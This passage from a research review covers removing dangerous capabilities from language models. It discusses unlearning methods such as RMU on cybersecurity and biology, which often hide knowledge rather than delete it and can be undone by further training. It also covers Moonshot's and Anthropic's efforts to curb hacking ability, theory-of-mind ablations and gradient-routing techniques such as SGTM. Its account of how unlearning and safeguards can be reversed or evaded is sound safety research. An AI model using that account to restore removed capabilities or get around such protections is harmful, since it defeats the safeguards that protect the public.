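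Sondej and Yang had found the opposite problem in a model that could still pick an answer from a list of options but no longer produced it without them. Either format can be the stricter test, so a method that has really removed a fact should pass both.

14 out of 23 is striking, but "most" is an easy threshold to meet if a model can guess well. The questions a model answered correctly before unlearning probably include many that it could guess, like those O'Brien and colleagues removed from the biology test. A model with no security knowledge might therefore rank the right answer first on far more than 25% of them. Testing a control model trained without security texts would show how much of the result comes from guessing.

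### Two ways of hiding an answer

Shone and Dunlap also looked at what unlearning had changed inside the models, and found two main patterns.

In the first group, text about security disrupts the model's internal calculations before the model reaches an answer. On other subjects, the model works more or less normally. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a certain trigger, which here is the subject of security. According to 凤凰网, the methods that appear to do best on the usual test belong to this group.

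This shouldn't be surprising, since RMU's loss rewards exactly this behaviour and contains no term for whether the facts are still in the weights.

The disturbance also makes the ranking of full answers less informative, because the question and the answers are both about security and can trigger it. Some of the nine models that didn't rank most of the answers correctly may therefore still have contained the knowledge. In several of the models, interventions on the internal calculations returned suppressed answers to first place.

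A trigger could also explain collateral loss without any sharing of stored facts. A question about how to configure a firewall resembles the forget set in wording and subject, even if the model stores the answer far from anything dangerous. If the question sets off the disturbance, the model will fail it. This may be why RMU's computer security scores fell. The loss would then depend on how similar the harmless text is to the forget set in the model's hidden states, a form of entanglement, and not on whether the two kinds of knowledge depend on each other.

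In the second pattern, the answer seems to form partway through the network, and the last layers then suppress it. According to 凤凰网, the methods that work this way are gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, which is designed to withstand further training. The neurons involved respond to all kinds of text, so they aren't specific to security.

One likely reason is that these methods calculate their loss from the words the model predicts. Changing the last steps before the prediction directly changes that loss, even if the earlier layers keep the information they store. Deeb and Roger deliberately created a similar situation with birthdays stored in frozen layers, and Shone and Dunlap's result suggests that it can also happen unintentionally.

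Their work on other fine-tuned models supports this. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. Unlearning is a kind of fine-tuning, so it may strengthen or weaken existing functions more easily than it breaks the connections that store a fact.

In the companion study, Shone and Dunlap tried to make a model get 18 test facts wrong by directly changing individual neurons. According to 凤凰网, 15 of these facts required changes to between 44 and 273 neurons. After changes to the neurons involved in recalling that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer. It had lost the fact but kept enough related knowledge to make a plausible guess. By contrast, most of the 23 unlearned models still preferred the original answers.

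If a method only disturbs or blocks the answers, comparing how fast security and virology knowledge returns can't show which subject is more deeply embedded in the model.

### What a recovered answer is worth

Another 2026 experiment probed six public checkpoints of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each of which had unlearned WMDP's biology material by a different method. It didn't test cybersecurity, but it used several of the same methods.

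It tested whether the models knew the answers but were refusing to give them. Only one checkpoint, a variant of RMU, allowed a clean test. Switching off its refusals brought back no measurable knowledge, and the confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points. The ordinary tendency to decline harmful requests was therefore not what was hiding the answers in that model.

Further training on unrelated material had much larger effects, but they varied widely by method. The RMU model's biology score rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, close to the original model's 73.2%. The score of a model trained to reply "I don't know" rose only from 35.2% to 40.4%. This result is consistent with the good results of JensUn, which also trains a stock reply, but one checkpoint per method is too few to show that stock replies are the reason.

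Further training raised the gradient difference model's biology score from 26.4% to 54.1%, but it also raised the model's MMLU score from 24.9%, the level of guessing, to 54.7%. Unlearning had left this model unable to answer almost any question, and the further training seems to have restored its general ability. The training material didn't contain the biology being tested, so the model must still have held that knowledge after unlearning. However, its recovery doesn't show that the method had ever targeted biology specifically.

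The experiment also tested whether the model's written explanations supported the options it chose. An intervention inside the RMU model changed many answers from wrong to right. In a small sample of these, the explanation supported the answer only 40% of the time. The other explanations contradicted the answer, made no sense or were irrelevant. Some of this was general damage, because the model also gave contradictory or incoherent explanations for 37% of the answers it had got right throughout, compared with about 7% for the original model.

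A multiple-choice score can therefore overstate how much usable knowledge has returned. This matters more for cybersecurity than for a single fact such as a birthday, because an attack takes many steps and each has to follow from the one before. A model that can pick the right option but can't explain it would probably fail early in an attack.

### From quiz questions to working exploits

*The WMDP Benchmark* argued that an unlearned model lacks the knowledge a malicious user would need, even if someone gets around its refusals. That claim is about what people can do with the model, but RMU's cybersecurity results come from multiple-choice questions.

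A model can fail those questions and still be able to hack, or pass them after losing that ability. When it works on a program, it can read the code, much as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could read a biology abstract in the prompt. If it works as an agent, it can also run the code and read the error messages. Forgotten facts may therefore matter less than they do in a quiz.

The reverse is also possible. A disturbance that starts whenever text concerns security might ruin a long piece of work on an exploit, even if every fact is still in the weights. RMU could then suppress the skill quite well without removing any knowledge, at least until someone trained the model further. The quiz scores don't show whether either possibility is true.

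Some tests measure the skill itself. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, which gives a model a vulnerability and measures whether it can develop a complete exploit. Running such a test before and after unlearning, together with a test of ordinary programming, would address the second claim directly.

### Moonshot's comparison

The closest published result comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which announced in October 2026 that it had reduced the hacking ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to release. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) linked the decision to worries about attacks by increasingly autonomous AI.

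According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as the company scaled up the later stages of training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage after the initial pretraining, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. For the release, Moonshot left the security material out of both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

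It then ran an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to use the flaw to run code of its choice. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81.0% for the release version.

Maier calls the effect modest, since a model that succeeds on four tasks in five is still very capable. Allowing three attempts may make the effect look smaller than it is, however. If the attempts were independent and every task equally hard, a success rate of p per attempt would give

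share solved within three attempts = 1 − (1 − p)³.

The two results would then correspond to success rates of about 54% and 43% per attempt, a drop of about a fifth. This is only a rough guide, because real tasks differ in difficulty and a model that fails a task once will often fail it again in the same way. The share of unsolved tasks doubled from 9.5% to 19.0%.

The 9.5-point difference could also be partly luck. Maier doesn't give the number of tasks, so readers can't tell how strong this evidence is. Both percentages would fit a test with as few as 21 tasks, of which one version solved 19 and the other 17.

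Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as the previous one, Kimi K3, with much more post-training across hundreds of domains. Moonshot had taken the security material out of this additional training, but the released version was still substantially better at these tasks than K3. The most natural explanation is that practice at general programming also made it better at exploiting flaws, as one would expect if the two share a skill. Some security material may also have slipped past the filter.

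O'Brien and colleagues filtered virology out of the whole of training, while Moonshot's K3.1 Pro inherited whatever security knowledge K3 already had. The result therefore shows what happens when a developer stops adding security training to a model that already has such knowledge, but not how well a model could hack if it had learned to program without training on any text about attacks.

It also does not show how much coding ability the model lost through the removal. Moonshot AI reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. On the company's internal test of long coding projects, it scored 61.2%, up from 55.95% for K3. The model is clearly still strong at coding after the removal. But K3 had less post-training, so the gain could hide a loss of several points from the removal. Measuring that loss would require coding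 scores for the version that kept the security material, and Maier reports only that version's exploit score.

### Anthropic's two approaches

Anthropic tried something similar with Claude Opus 4.7, released earlier in 2026. ITPro quotes the company as saying that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cybersecurity capabilities.

The outcome was at least consistent with the aim. The Decoder describes a big improvement in coding, while thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on Anthropic's documentation for the model, puts its security abilities at about the level of its predecessor, Opus 4.6. If better coding usually comes with better hacking, as Moonshot's experience suggests, then a model that improves only at coding is evidence that developers can partly separate the two. But Opus 4.6 and 4.7 differ in many ways, so comparing them can't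 show what the experiment contributed. Anthropic called it an experiment and didn't claim to have removed any particular knowledge.

Anthropic used a different kind of protection for its later flagship models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with two levels of safeguards. The model was Anthropic's most capable yet in coding and cybersecurity, and it substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all reported security tests, including ExploitBench. Anthropic gives vetted users direct access to Mythos, while everyone else gets Fable, which has additional safeguards that block some riskier work.

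The safeguards restrict the use of the skill but leave it in the weights, so they would not protect a model that anyone can download, such as Moonshot's. Like unlearning, they also have to deal with the overlap between what attackers and defenders need. Fable lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code because defenders need to do that too. Anthropic keeps a wider safety margin for other tasks, and accepts that its classifiers, the programs that screen requests, will block some harmless ones.

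## Reasoning about other people's beliefs and intentions

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel, and to use this to explain or predict what they do. Psychologists often test it with stories about false beliefs. In one story, James puts his car keys in a drawer and goes out to exercise. While he is away, his wife Linda moves the keys to a cabinet. The test asks where James will look for the keys when he gets back. The correct answer is the drawer, because he doesn't know that they have moved. Someone who only kept track of where the keys were, and not what James believes, would say the cabinet.

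Almost every novel, conversation or news story involves people with beliefs and intentions, so theory of mind shares training texts with much of what a model learns. Finding security flaws is also a broad skill, but most texts don't require it. Theory of mind probably shares many mechanisms with other abilities too, since a reader has to keep track of who saw what before working out what anyone believes. The entanglement hypothesis therefore predicts that theory of mind will be very hard to remove without serious damage to other abilities.

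Most of the evidence on this ability comes from ablation, not from unlearning with a forget set. Ablation can show how much else depends on the same parts of a model, but not how hard it would be to train the ability away or how quickly it would return.

### A tiny set of sensitive weights

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for the individual weights that matter most to theory of mind. (They are a different team from the one that taught models invented biographies.) They wrote stories like the one about James and calculated, for each weight w, how strongly the model's loss on the answer depends on it:

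sensitivity of w = average over questions of (slope of the loss with respect to w)².

Squaring is needed because the slopes for different questions roughly cancel out in a trained model. If one question has a slope of +3 and another has a slope of −3, the average slope is zero, even though moving the weight in either direction would make one of the answers worse. Squaring the slopes before averaging them gives a sensitivity of 9.

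Changing the most sensitive weights lowered theory-of-mind scores, but it also made the models much worse at predicting ordinary text. Wu and colleagues therefore left unchanged any of these weights that were also among the most important for predicting web pages. They set each remaining sensitive weight to the average of the other weights in its matrix.

Disturbing as little as 0.001% of a model's weights in this way substantially lowered its scores. For Llama 3 8B the figure was 0.003%, or at most about 200,000 weights. Changing the same number of weights at random had almost no effect.

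Wu and colleagues tested 14 models that use rotary position embedding, a common way to represent the positions of words in a text, and one model that doesn't. The average theory-of-mind score fell by between 6 and 23 points in 13 of the 14 rotary models and barely changed in the other, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These drops are probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers tried 25 sizes of weight set on each model and reported the most damaging one.

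### The control stories suffered too

The test also contains control stories in which nobody is mistaken. Linda might leave the keys in the drawer, or phone James to say she has moved them. James then looks where the keys really are, so a model can answer correctly without tracking what he believes. If the disturbed weights were used specifically for theory of mind, scores on the control stories should have fallen less than scores on the false-belief stories.

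The table averages the two false-belief scores and the six control scores for three of the models and for all 14.

| Model | False-belief stories | Control stories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 57.0 → 26.0 | 63.3 → 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 77.8 → 80.0 | 55.2 → 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.8 → 18.8 | 72.9 → 51.7 |
| Average of all 14 | 40.9 → 32.2 | 62.7 → 50.0 |

The disturbance seems to have made the models worse at following short stories in general, not just at reasoning about false beliefs. Across all 14 models, scores on the false-belief stories and the control stories both fell by about a fifth. Llama 3 8B seems to have lost its theory of mind and little else, but its sister model, which has the same architecture and extra training to follow instructions, got slightly better at false beliefs and much worse at the control stories.

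Other test results are consistent with this. When Wu and colleagues asked the models to repeat a passage of up to 100 tokens word for word, most of the disturbed models did considerably worse than the originals, especially on longer passages. Most also scored lower on MMLU, the broad exam. Business ethics was among the subjects with the largest drops, and scores on moral scenarios and logical fallacies also fell sharply. Scores on global facts and school mathematics fell less, and some rose. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models' long-term memory stayed largely intact, while they became worse at handling the text they were given.

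The paper calls the damage to ordinary text prediction marginal, which is true of some of the models. In Llama 3.2 3B, the loss on Wikipedia text rose by well under 1%. In Llama 3 8B, the model with the most convincing fall in false-belief scores, it rose by about 11%. By comparison, Sondej and Yang stopped unlearning once a similar loss had risen by 0.1%.

### The link to word position

The sensitive weights with the largest values were in the parts of the model that control attention, which lets it draw on earlier words. The model computes a query vector and a key vector for each token. The dot product of one token's query with an earlier token's key determines how much the model draws on the earlier token when processing the later one.

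On its own, this dot product takes no account of how far apart the two tokens are. Rotary position embedding adds that information by splitting each vector into pairs of numbers and rotating every pair like the hand of a clock. At position p, pair number m turns through the angle

θ(p, m) = p · b^(−2m/d),

where b is a large constant and d is the length of the vector. Since queries and keys both rotate, their dot product depends on the distance between the tokens and not on where in the text they stand. The fastest pair (m = 0) turns by one radian per token, so it is back near its starting point after about six tokens and can't distinguish a word six places back from one right next to it. The slower pairs can keep track of much longer distances.

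In trained models, a few of the slow pairs tend to have unusually large values. Wu and colleagues found that the theory-of-mind weights cluster around these pairs. Disturbing those weights also changed how much attention the models gave to the first token of the text. Models usually direct spare attention to this token, which researchers call an attention sink. In one layer, more than 30% of the sinks shifted to other tokens, such as commas.

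At the affected positions, the average angle between the query and the first token's key grew from 66.5° to 69.2°, and both vectors became slightly shorter. These averages imply that their dot product fell by about a fifth. Wu and colleagues conclude that the disturbance overwhelms the information about position. But rotary embedding had changed that angle by only about 0.1°, so the measurement is better evidence that the sink weakened than that the model lost track of where words were. The copying test can't distinguish between these explanations either, because its score counts how many of the original words reappear and ignores their order.

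Jamba-1.5-Mini, the one model without rotary embedding, gives the position account some support. None of the weight sets lowered its theory-of-mind score, and the reported set raised it from 61.8 to 63.4. However, Jamba also combines attention with a quite different kind of layer, so we can't tell from this one model which difference matters.

### Few parameters, but not separable ones

Whichever account of the mechanism is right, an ability can evidently depend on very few parameters and still be inseparable from the rest of the model. Similarly, cutting a hospital's power would stop surgery, but it would also disrupt everything else in the building. To know whether an ability is separable, one has to find out what else depends on the same parameters, and the number of parameters gives little indication of that.

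The roughly 200,000 weights that Wu and colleagues changed in Llama 3 8B are about as many as belong to 17 neurons in its MLP layers. Shone and Dunlap had to change between 44 and 273 neurons for most of the single facts they tested. The comparison is loose, because changing the weights only lowered the theory-of-mind scores. Still, a very general ability can apparently depend on fewer weights than the knowledge of who wrote a particular novel.

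Wu and colleagues removed the weights that matter most for web pages from the theory-of-mind list to prevent this kind of damage. This may have failed because most words on a web page are easy to predict from the few words before them. A weight that helps a model use information from much earlier in a text would then matter little on average and stay on the list. The answer to a false-belief question always depends on something earlier in the story, and Wu and colleagues calculated the sensitivities for those questions on the answer alone, so they may have found weights for using distant information in general.

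### Understanding what speakers mean

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, asked whether theory of mind shares mechanisms with pragmatic reasoning, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Someone who says "lovely weather" in a downpour is probably being ironic, and a listener has to consider what the speaker thinks of the rain to recognise this.

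They first tested 48 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions and 16 sets of pragmatic ones. Models that did well on one kind tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.68. Theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatic scores better than two general language tests did. These correlations could arise because some models are better than others at most things, so the ablations are more informative.

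To find the relevant parts of a model, Tsvilodub and colleagues borrowed a method from brain imaging. They compared the model's activity on questions that require theory of mind with its activity on similar questions that don't. In one pair, Nora has 20 euros to share with Ben and means to offer him half, but a glitch records her offer as one euro, and Ben rejects it. The target question is what Ben believes about Nora, and the control question is how much money he ends up with. A unit, which is one number in a layer's output, counts as relevant if its activity differs reliably between the two kinds of question.

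The researchers used eight versions of this procedure on 20 models. Each time, they set the relevant units to zero, up to 1% of all the units in the model. As a control, they instead set to zero an equal number of the units that had shown the least difference.

Averaged over all models and versions, switching off the relevant units lowered scores on both theory of mind and pragmatics slightly more than the control ablation, which switched off units chosen for their apparent irrelevance. On the scale of the study's statistical model, theory of mind fell by 0.25, which was 0.06 more than under the control, and pragmatics fell by 0.30, which was 0.07 more. Roughly three quarters of each drop therefore also occurred under the control. If this is the log-odds scale that such models normally use, a language model that started with 60% of its theory of mind answers right would lose about 6 points,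 of which about 1.5 would be specific to the relevant units.

The general language tests, on grammar and on whether one sentence follows from another, showed no clear loss. But the estimates were too uncertain for Tsvilodub and colleagues to establish that pragmatics had suffered more than general language. When they analysed the eight versions separately, only three damaged theory of mind and pragmatics more than the control ablation did. Those three didn't include the two versions built from questions about what speakers intend, which would be expected to matter most for pragmatics. They call this puzzling, and describe their evidence overall as suggestive.

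They also tested some of the models on entity tracking, or keeping track of what happens to people and things in a text. Ablation lowered these scores about as much as it lowered theory of mind and pragmatics scores, but its effect on other tests, such as reasoning by analogy, was less consistent. This fits with the losses on Wu and colleagues' control stories. In both studies, the parts of a model that matter for theory of mind also seem to help it keep track of where objects are.

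If theory of mind and pragmatics rely on the same mechanisms, weakening theory of mind to make a model less manipulative would probably also make it worse at understanding its users. Neither study tested manipulation or persuasion, which may also depend on other abilities.

### Neurons more specific to social tasks

A larger comparison suggests that social reasoning is more separable. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six ordinary models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. The nine social tasks cover emotions, beliefs, goals, relationships and moral norms.

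Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers. For example, Ali has just won a competition in one version and lost it in the other, and the question is how he feels. For each neuron, Han and colleagues estimated

importance = (activity in the original − activity in the alternative) × (effect of the neuron's activity on the answer).

They took the most important 0.1% of neurons for one task and tested whether the model also needed them for another. While the model worked on the second task, they replaced those neurons' activity with their activity on the alternative version of the problem. If the model needed the neurons, this should push it towards the wrong answer. The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

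| Neurons chosen from | Fall on other tasks in the same domain | Fall on tasks in other domains | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.006 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | below 0.0001 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 0.021 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 0.074 |

Removing the neurons for social tasks did four times as much damage to other social tasks as to non-social tasks. This is some evidence that training produced a separate social component without anyone designing it, but it is weaker than the evidence for the other domains. Social reasoning was the only one of the four domains for which the difference was not statistically significant, and the same was true when Han and colleagues tested whether removing neurons from other domains damaged social tasks less than removing social neurons did (p = 0.146). A fall of 7.9 points also leaves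 most of the social ability in place.

Ablating more neurons does more damage, but the damage becomes less selective. Han and colleagues raised the share of neurons ablated in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 0.1% to 5%. Averaged over all four domains, the drop in performance within the targeted domain grew from 18.3 to 43.0 points, while the drop elsewhere grew from 2.0 to 16.6. An ability may therefore look quite separable when researchers only weaken it, but much less so when they try to remove most of it.

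Han and colleagues' findings don't necessarily conflict with those of Wu and colleagues. Comparing two nearly identical problems cancels out whatever the model does in the same way for both, including most of reading the sentence and tracking word positions. Han and colleagues also looked only at neurons in the MLP layers, so their method could not have picked out the attention weights that Wu and colleagues disturbed. A model could have neurons that are fairly specific to social judgments and still depend on shared machinery to make them. Switching off those neurons would then do limited harm to other abilities, while damaging the shared machinery would affect nearly everything.

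The tasks also differ. Most of the social problems are a sentence or two long and concern feelings, roles or norms, so the model has to keep track of much less than in a story about hidden keys.

### A model with a separate social component

Developers can also build the separation into a model. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) made four copies of every layer in five pretrained models with between 135 million and 3 billion parameters. They assigned these copies, called experts, to language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. A small network called a router sends each token to one expert at each layer.

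AlKhamissi and colleagues first trained the experts on 3,055 examples, assigning each sentence to a particular expert. About a third of the examples were chosen for social reasoning, including stories about beliefs, irony and the causes of emotions. The researchers then trained the router on the same examples, and finally trained the whole model on 939,000 general examples. The experts largely stayed specialised through this last stage, although nothing in it forced them to.

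In both of the models discussed most fully, removing the social expert, the component devoted to social reasoning, slightly improved scores on two mathematics tests. Removing the logic expert lowered those scores substantially, and removing the language expert damaged performance on almost everything.

It is less clear how much social reasoning the model loses when the expert is removed. On MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, AlKhamissi and colleagues found that some groups of questions relied on one expert while others drew on several. In an earlier version of the paper, removing the world-knowledge expert also significantly lowered scores on the social group in BIG-Bench Hard. That group is a rough measure of theory of mind, because another language model sorted the questions and included film recommendations and sport in the social group as well as sarcasm.

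A standard set of theory-of-mind questions, used much as in Tsvilodub and colleagues' study, also did poorly at identifying the social expert, although it did better in larger models. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the set's ten pairs of stories were too few.

Another reason to doubt that removing the expert removes the ability is that all four experts began as copies of the same pretrained layers, so each started with the original model's knowledge about people. Later training made the experts different, but nothing in it specifically pushed the other three to lose that knowledge. Taking out the social expert may therefore remove the part that the router usually selects for social questions and leave older copies of much of the same knowledge in place. Gradient routing is meant to avoid this problem by controlling where a model stores knowledge of a subject during training.

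None of these four studies trained a model again after the ablation to see how quickly theory of mind came back. The result would be hard to interpret without a baseline like the one O'Brien and colleagues got from their filtered models. To get one for theory of mind, researchers would have to leave nearly every text about people out of the training data, and the resulting model would lack much more than theory of mind.

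## Models trained to keep a subject separate

Gradient routing controls which weights each text can update from the start of training, so that knowledge of a chosen subject builds up in a part of the network that the developer can later delete. If knowledge is hard to remove because it is entangled with other knowledge, the chosen subject should be much easier to remove from models trained this way.

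### Choosing which weights learn from a text

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) multiplied the gradients in each part of the network by a factor, usually 0 or 1, that depended on the training text. A part with a factor of 0 learns little or nothing from that text, although it still helps to predict the text.

Researchers added extra neurons to a small language model and trained it on children's stories. They routed the training updates from words in stories about forests and trees to those neurons, then deleted the neurons after training. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this removed the subject more effectively than leaving the labelled stories out of the training data.

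Another experiment by Cloud and colleagues suggests why. In a model with 303 million parameters, they routed the word "California" to a single number in the hidden states. After training, the words most closely tied to that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed. Routing a narrow set of examples also draws related material into the same place, an effect they call absorption.

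### Selective Gradient Masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). To separate biology from the rest of Wikipedia, they reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each MLP layer and one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between words. They then treated articles in three ways.

| Training text | Does the biology part help with the prediction? | Which weights learn? |
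|---|---|---|
| Articles labelled as biology | Yes | Only the biology part |
| A random 10% of other articles | No | Only the rest of the network |
| The remaining 90% of other articles | Yes | All weights |

Because of the 10%, the rest of the network learns to work without the biology part. After training, the researchers set every weight in the biology part to zero.

The 90% will contain some biology that nobody labelled, perhaps in the life story of a naturalist or an article about a disease, and the rules allow the whole network to learn it. But once the biology part has learned from the labelled articles, it responds strongly to any text about biology. The change to a weight depends partly on how active its input is, as in the formula Sondej and Yang used to compare facts, so unlabelled biology should change the biology part more than it changes an equally large part of the rest. As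 the biology part gets better at predicting such text, the other weights have smaller errors to correct.

Shilov and colleagues found evidence of this drift in a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. With all the masking turned off, Spanish text produced much larger gradients in the Spanish part than English text did, relative to the size of the weights. In the rest of the network, the two languages produced gradients of similar size, so gradient size alone doesn't explain why so little Spanish ended up there.

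They measured how much did end up there by asking how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to read to do equally well:

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run.

When a fifth of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the SGTM model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of about 0.7%. With data filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. SGTM's leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. But English and Spanish have fairly distinct vocabularies, so they are probably much easier to separate than biology and medicine.

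### Biology in a Wikipedia model

For the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens, of which 3.7% came from articles labelled as biology. They compared SGTM with two data filters. The weak filter removed the biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on the adjacent subjects of medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

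Losses are hard to compare across subjects, so they converted them into computing effort:

compute penalty = 1 − (compute with which ordinary training reaches the same loss ÷ compute of the full ordinary run).

A penalty of 95% means that ordinary training would have reached the same loss with 5% of the compute.

| Method | Biology | Adjacent subjects | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
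| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models did better than the ordinary one on general subjects because they were trained for the same number of steps and so were trained on more text about those subjects. Using SGTM was equivalent to losing about 5% of the training compute on those subjects, though the paper also gives the figure as 6%.

SGTM removed the most biology, but it also removed far more adjacent knowledge than the weak filter did. Absorption may be the reason, because it draws in unlabelled biology without separating it from medicine that resembles biology, and the deletion then removes both. Shilov and colleagues still found a better trade-off with SGTM. When they compared the models at points in training where all of them predicted the adjacent subjects equally well, the SGTM model was the worst at biology.

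The SGTM model was weak in biology even before the deletion, with a compute penalty of 85% on the subject. Shilov and colleagues also tried a looser version, with 256 reserved neurons and some shared weights that biology articles could update. Its penalty was 30% before the deletion and 88% afterwards. A model apparently needs either more reserved neurons or more help from shared weights to learn biology well, and the looser version had both. If a developer wanted to give trusted users the full model, the version that separated biology most cleanly would therefore serve them poorly on that subject.

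### How long relearning took

Shilov and colleagues then trained the models on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until the models predicted biology as well as the ordinary model did. They also tested an ordinary model after applying RMU unlearning to it.

| Model | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, then RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
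| SGTM | 92 million |

Relearning therefore took about seven times as long after SGTM as after RMU. The original training data contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology, so the SGTM model needed about two thirds of that amount to catch up, and the RMU model needed less than a tenth.

The filtered models again show how long first-time learning takes, and the SGTM model took at least as long to relearn biology. Its slightly worse general knowledge might have slowed it down, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the comparison with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general knowledge matched the SGTM model's. This time the SGTM model took about as long as the weakly filtered one, but its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that the deletion removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

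### Changing the model and keeping everything else the same

SGTM removes biology by deleting the part of the model that holds it, so its success doesn't show whether less entangled knowledge is also easier to remove with standard unlearning methods. Wybitul and colleagues tested this in September 2026 by using SGTM to train models with different degrees of separation, leaving the biology part in place, and applying three of those standard methods.

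Researchers trained six models of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, using SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. They put all the SGTM steps at the end because even a small share of them, scattered through training, would have substantially separated biology from other knowledge, an effect called absorption.

To check the separation, they compared the averaged hidden states of articles on different subjects. One of their measures, the Variance Entanglement Score (VES), comes from Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*. For a forget set F and a retain set R, it is

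VES = (average of ‖x − m_F‖² over F + average of ‖x − m_R‖² over R) ÷ ½(‖m_F − m‖² + ‖m_R − m‖²),

where x is the vector for one example, m_F and m_R are the averages of the two sets, and m is the average of everything. The top measures how spread out each set is, and the bottom measures how far apart they are. Suppose the two sets are equally large, each has an average squared spread of 1, and their centres are 2 apart. Each centre is then 1 from the overall average, and the score is 2 ÷ 1 = 2. If the centres move to 4 apart, the score falls to 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. A lower score means less entanglement.

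Zhao and colleagues had used the score on image classifiers. They chose forget sets with low, medium and high entanglement, and every unlearning method did worst on the highly entangled sets. But the sets contained different images, so the highly entangled ones may have been harder to unlearn for other reasons. Wybitul and colleagues used the same articles throughout and changed only how they trained the model.

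The other two measures were maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the overall shapes of two clouds of points as well as their centres, and the sliced Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points of one cloud would have to move to match the other. On all three measures, more SGTM moved biology further from the other subjects. The biggest change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models are closer to two groups of three than to a smooth scale.

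Biology separated from the adjacent subjects about two thirds as much as from the rest of Wikipedia. The adjacent subjects also separated from the rest, although SGTM treated these two groups the same way. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that absorption explains this too, because articles on medicine contain unlabelled biology.

### What separation saved

The three unlearning methods were weighted gradient ascent, RMU and weight divergence regularisation. Weighted gradient ascent is a form of gradient difference that concentrates on words the model predicts confidently. Weight divergence regularisation trains on the retain set while pushing the weights as far as possible from their original values.

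Wybitul and colleagues compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, meaning the typical probability of the correct next token had fallen by about a third. The table shows how much less damage the more separated models suffered than the model trained without SGTM.

| Unlearning method | Damage to retained knowledge | Damage to adjacent knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
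| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear order |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times lower | Slightly lower |

The results for weight divergence regularisation are uncertain because the six models' error ranges overlap for both kinds of damage. Its loss contains no biology text to direct the damage at biology, which may be why separation helped this method so little.

The one clear exception with RMU was the model with 20% SGTM. It lost about as little retained knowledge as the well-separated models, even though it was among the entangled ones on all three measures. But RMU affected the retained loss only about a hundredth as much as weight divergence regularisation did, so a fourfold reduction was small in absolute terms. The damage to adjacent subjects may have been too small for the experiment to rank the models.

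This is the most direct evidence so far that entanglement increases collateral loss, but it comes from only six models. Wybitul and colleagues repeated the unlearning with five random seeds, which shows how much the unlearning varied but not how much two models trained the same way would differ.

Wybitul and colleagues also acknowledge that SGTM may have changed more than entanglement. It is designed to concentrate biology in a few weights, which alone could make unlearning easier. The most separated models probably also knew less biology, since Shilov and colleagues' strict version learned it badly. Wybitul and colleagues measured each model's losses from its own starting point, but a rise of 0.4 may not represent the same amount of forgetting in a model that knew little to start with.

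The experiment did not include retraining the models after unlearning. It therefore supports the part of the entanglement hypothesis about collateral loss, but does not show whether less entangled knowledge returns more slowly.

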